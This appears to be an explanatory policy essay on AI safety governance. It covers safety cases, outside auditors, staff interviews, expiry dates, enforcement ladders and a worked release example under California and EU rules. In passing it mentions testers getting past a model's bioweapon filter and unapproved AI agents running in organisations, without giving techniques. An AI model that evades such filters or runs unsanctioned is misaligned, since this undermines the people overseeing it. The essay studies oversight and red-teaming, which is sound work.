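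California already protects some employees who raise objections, but Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed the group who qualify. The law may not protect an engineer outside the safety team who spots a problem.

### Stating what would prove the author wrong

Rosenbacke and colleagues also argue that anyone who calls a system safe should say what would show it to be unsafe. The safety lead might write that she will withdraw her claim about the filter if testers get past it more than twice in 1,000 new attempts, or if engineers retrain the model. Stating such conditions is meant to prevent the kind of complacency that spoiled the Nimrod's safety case. The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) similarly requires developers that sign its safety chapter to describe the foreseeable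 conditions under which their reasons for accepting a risk would no longer hold.

The author may still choose conditions that are unlikely to arise, so someone else should argue the opposite case. Barrett and colleagues did this with their counter-cases. A company could do it with much less work by giving a tester from another team two days to write the best argument against release. The DeepMind review shows that outsiders can find doubts the authors had missed, but it doesn't show whether finding them made the model's use any safer.

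Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of the devil's advocate, an official whom the Catholic Church paid for four centuries to argue against every candidate for sainthood. John Paul II stripped the office of its power in 1983 and went on to canonise more people than the popes of the previous five centuries combined. But he may have weakened the office because he wanted more saints, in which case its loss of power explains less of the increase than it seems to. A company that wants to release a model could similarly appoint a mild critic.

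### Choosing and paying the auditor

The evidence is strongest for preventing audited companies from choosing and paying their own auditors. That evidence comes mainly from the Gujarat experiment, which also changed other parts of the audits. In AI, many assessors are small organisations that could easily become dependent on the companies they assess, as Tech Policy Press points out. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds that the White House accord does not define independence or say who is qualified. A firm could help design a company's safety controls and then audit them. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assessments, so she would benefit from stricter qualifications, but her objection is sound.

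The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body to accredit and fund assessors. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a common fund, and suggest testing any arrangement by asking who can fire the supervisor and who pays the pension. The six companies in the accord could pay into such a fund. Its staff would assign an evaluator to each company and receive her report when the company did.

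The fund's staff would have to know enough to choose evaluators well, and there are few to choose from. A European think tank, interface, wanted the EU's code to require outside assessment by default, with an exemption only after a four-week search. It argued that a firm default would give new evaluation organisations the certainty they need to enter the market.

### Interviewing the staff

The AI auditor Maurice Chiodo argues that auditors also need to talk to people. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) describes how an assessor can draw up a matrix of who is responsible for what at each stage of a system's life, then interview those people about whether they did it. At the safety lead's company, an auditor could ask her, the junior tester and the product manager separately who had tried to get past the filter and for how long. If their answers differed, the auditor would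 know what to look up.

The evidence for including interviews in audits comes mainly from accidents such as Piper Alpha and the Nimrod, where interviews could have revealed what the documents left out. Nobody seems to have compared audits that include interviews with audits that don't. Twenty one-hour interviews would take about half a week of the company's staff time. They would be much less useful if managers sat in on them.

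### Common forms and free explanation

Winecoff and Bogen found good reasons both for standard forms and for letting people depart from them. Standard fields make models easier to find and compare, and software can act on them automatically. For example, it can schedule a review if the safety lead enters four failures and the limit is two. But a fixed form can also oversimplify a risk, or require a safeguard that doesn't suit the model. In one study, practitioners added technical details to a standard form even after researchers had told them not to. Winecoff and Bogen suggest a common template that each field or company can adapt.

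For audits, CDT (2025) recommends disclosing the methods, the assumptions and the system version the assessor examined. These facts take a few minutes to write down, and a reader needs the version number to tell whether an audit still applies. A release record could have fixed fields for the version, test result, limit, date and owner, followed by a page of explanation. The evidence here concerns whether people can use the documents, and there is little on whether the documented models cause less harm.

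### Scaling effort to risk

A company cannot do all of this for every update. Barrett and colleagues suggest borrowing a method from carmakers, who consider how severe a failure would be, how often people would be exposed to it, and how easily someone could control it. By this method, a model that thousands of employees use and that might help with a biological weapon would need far more scrutiny than a tool that corrects spelling. The evidence from Gujarat and the American inspection studies gives fairly good support for matching scrutiny to risk, since inspections did more good where regulators targeted them well.

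In those studies, though, regulators did the targeting. A company that rates its own risks has a reason to rate them low, much as New York employers could decide that the hiring-tool law did not apply to them. Someone outside the company should at least check a sample of the low ratings.

CDT also recommends matching an assessment's scope to its goal. A narrow question is more likely to produce a finding that someone can act on, but an auditor who asks only narrow questions may miss the main problem. Industry proposals for outside assessment mostly concern catastrophes. According to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026), CDT warned that these proposals may miss harms to civil rights, and that the rules could become "regulatory moats" that protect large companies from smaller rivals.

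### Expiry dates

Rosenbacke and colleagues want every AI agent (a program that keeps acting on an instruction) to have a named owner, a one-line purpose and a date on which it stops unless renewed. They cite a 2026 survey in which 82% of organisations had found unapproved agents running. They call the survey rough because a vendor of control tools paid for it.

A safety document could expire in the same way. The safety lead's page would lapse after six months or when engineers retrained the model, whichever came first. SB 53 has a mild version of this rule. Large developers must update their frameworks every year, as the law firm ZwillGen (2025) notes. Annual renewal takes little effort, but developers can end up changing only the date.

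Rae and Provan's work on clutter suggests that a company should also drop any question from its forms if nobody has used the answers for a year. Evidence for this rule is thin, because studies of clutter explain why it builds up but don't measure what happens when a company removes it. The rule also doesn't justify destroying past answers, which investigators may need and which EU law can require a provider to keep.

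### Attaching consequences

Miranda Bogen, CDT's chief technologist and a former head of responsible AI strategy at Meta, says outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". The Gujarat results support her, since pollution fell mainly at plants that had reason to fear the regulator. By contrast, ARI, an advocacy group that wants stronger rules, observes in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement in California will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

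Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a ladder of responses like the one bank supervisors use, from a question to a warning to an order. At the top, an outside supervisor could halt a few listed actions, such as releasing a model above a stated level of capability. They concede that such powers are worthless if nobody uses them. The Swiss regulator had concerns about Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest powers, and the bank collapsed in 2023.

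A consequence can also be a reward, and the one California has chosen could backfire. Moses (2026) explains in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that if someone sues a developer over harm from its AI, a voluntary audit under SB 813 will be "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the developer's liability. This may persuade companies to hire auditors, but it could also lead judges to treat a clean audit as proof of care, as they came to treat grievance procedures in discrimination cases.

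Findings also have to reach someone who can act on them. The Carnegie report by Ziosi and others says the early choices that will shape California's law include how to sort incident reports, which companies to cover and how detailed their frameworks should be. It recommends that the state build its capacity for outside evaluation and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. These recommendations are sensible, but they cost public money, and a state office without enough staff to read the reports it receives would be in much the same position as the regulator in Gujarat.

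### Where the principles conflict

If the safety lead expects journalists or a plaintiff's lawyer to read her doubts, she may leave out the most serious ones. Rosenbacke and colleagues would give the full record to the outside supervisor and publish only who owned the decision, whether anyone challenged it and what happened. The company could withhold the contents for a stated reason and period, but could never hide that the record existed. This seems the best available compromise, though the public would have to trust the supervisor, as readers of METR's redacted reviews have to trust METR. No AI company yet has such a supervisor.

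Comparability and judgement conflict most clearly in audits. One respondent to a consultation by NTIA, a US government agency, thought that auditors who could be liable for false assurance should stay as close as possible to yes-or-no questions. An auditor can safely confirm that a company ran a test, but she might be sued for her opinion on whether the test was any good. A report could give both answers under separate headings, so that a regulator could compare the facts across companies without mistaking the auditor's opinion for fact.

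Independence is harder to reconcile with knowledge. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, says that internal teams know their systems deeply while outsiders bring independence and fresh perspectives. This view serves its members' interests, but it is true. Few people have both knowledge and independence, and they change jobs. After working on the Carnegie report, one of its writers joined Anthropic, another joined the California office that receives incident reports, and one of its advisers joined OpenAI. Rosenbacke and colleagues recommend a cooling-off period before a supervisor can work for a company she has supervised, but accept that supervisors will always depend on companies for some of their expertise. A former insider paired with someone who has never worked in the industry might do better than either alone.

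A one-page record is more likely to be read than a fifty-page one, but it has to leave things out. Winecoff and Bogen describe a study in which many non-technical staff could not work out a model's basic purpose from its documentation, so more detail does not always inform people. The usual answer is a short page with the full evidence behind it, but the page should also list every unresolved problem, even if this makes it longer. A short page without that list would not have been enough for the Nimrod, whose open hazards were in reports that hardly anyone read.

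### One release from first test to later review

Suppose the safety lead's company applies all these principles to its next model. The company earns more than $500 million a year, trained the model with more than 10^26 operations, and operates in California, Illinois and the EU, where it has signed the code's safety chapter. The dangerous requests concern biological weapons, so California's law covers them.

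| Stage | What the company does | Does current law require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Before the test | The safety lead writes that three usable answers in 300 will stop the release. The product manager signs as owner of the decision. | Partly. California requires a published account of how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but no limit for each test and no named owner. |
| First test | The model gives usable help 4 times in 300. Engineers add a filter, and a repeat test gives 0 in 300. | Yes for the testing. The company largely decides which results stop a release, but must then follow its own framework. |
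| Argument | She writes a page on why the filter should work and what would show that it doesn't. | Under the EU code, in a longer report. |
| Challenge | A tester from another team gets past the filter twice in 400 attempts and writes the case against release. | No. |
| Outside check | An evaluator whom a common fund chose and paid interviews staff and repeats the tests. | Partly. The code requires outside evaluators, with exceptions. Illinois requires a yearly audit. Neither requires a common fund. |
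| Decision | The owner answers the objection in writing. A supervisor gets the full record and the public gets a summary. | Partly. California requires a public report and the EU code a report to the AI Office, but neither has to include the objection. |
| Retraining | The page expires, and she repeats the tests. | Partly. A substantial change requires a new report in California, and signatories of the code must update theirs when its reasoning no longer holds. |
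| A bypass six months later | The company records it and reviews the original decision. | Only if it counts as a serious incident. A bypass that harms nobody probably does not. |
| Yearly review | Staff drop questions whose answers nobody used. | No, though California requires a yearly review of the framework. |

The tester's two successes are the most useful result in the table. The safety lead's 300 attempts produced no failures, but she can be 95% confident only that the true failure rate is below about 1%, and only for attempts like hers. The tester tried different tricks, and two worked. The product manager then has to either explain in writing why he will release the model anyway or wait while engineers fix the filter. Without the limit and the objection on record, he could have pointed to the clean repeat test and released the model that afternoon.

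These steps might take ten person-days, which would cost about $14,000 at the rate assumed earlier for outside reviewers. If they delayed the model's release by three days, the company would also lose about $4 million in sales, assuming the model would earn $42 million a month. The company could avoid most of that loss by starting the challenge while engineers were still finishing the model, but the engineers might then change something the tester had already checked.

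The EU code comes closest to the whole sequence. The law firm BCLP says signatories must send their report before the model goes on the market, and that the code suggests assigning clear responsibility for overseeing risks, at senior level where appropriate. Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, and a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, get access to models and order recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). It is too early to tell whether it will use these powers.

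California may soon require more. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to make recommendations by 16 November on compulsory outside verification and embedded auditors. On 26 November, Broadband Breakfast reported that he wanted action within 30 days on proposals for outside oversight of large developers and a state power to shut down systems in an emergency. A company could write down its limits before testing and name the owner of each release without waiting for the state to act.
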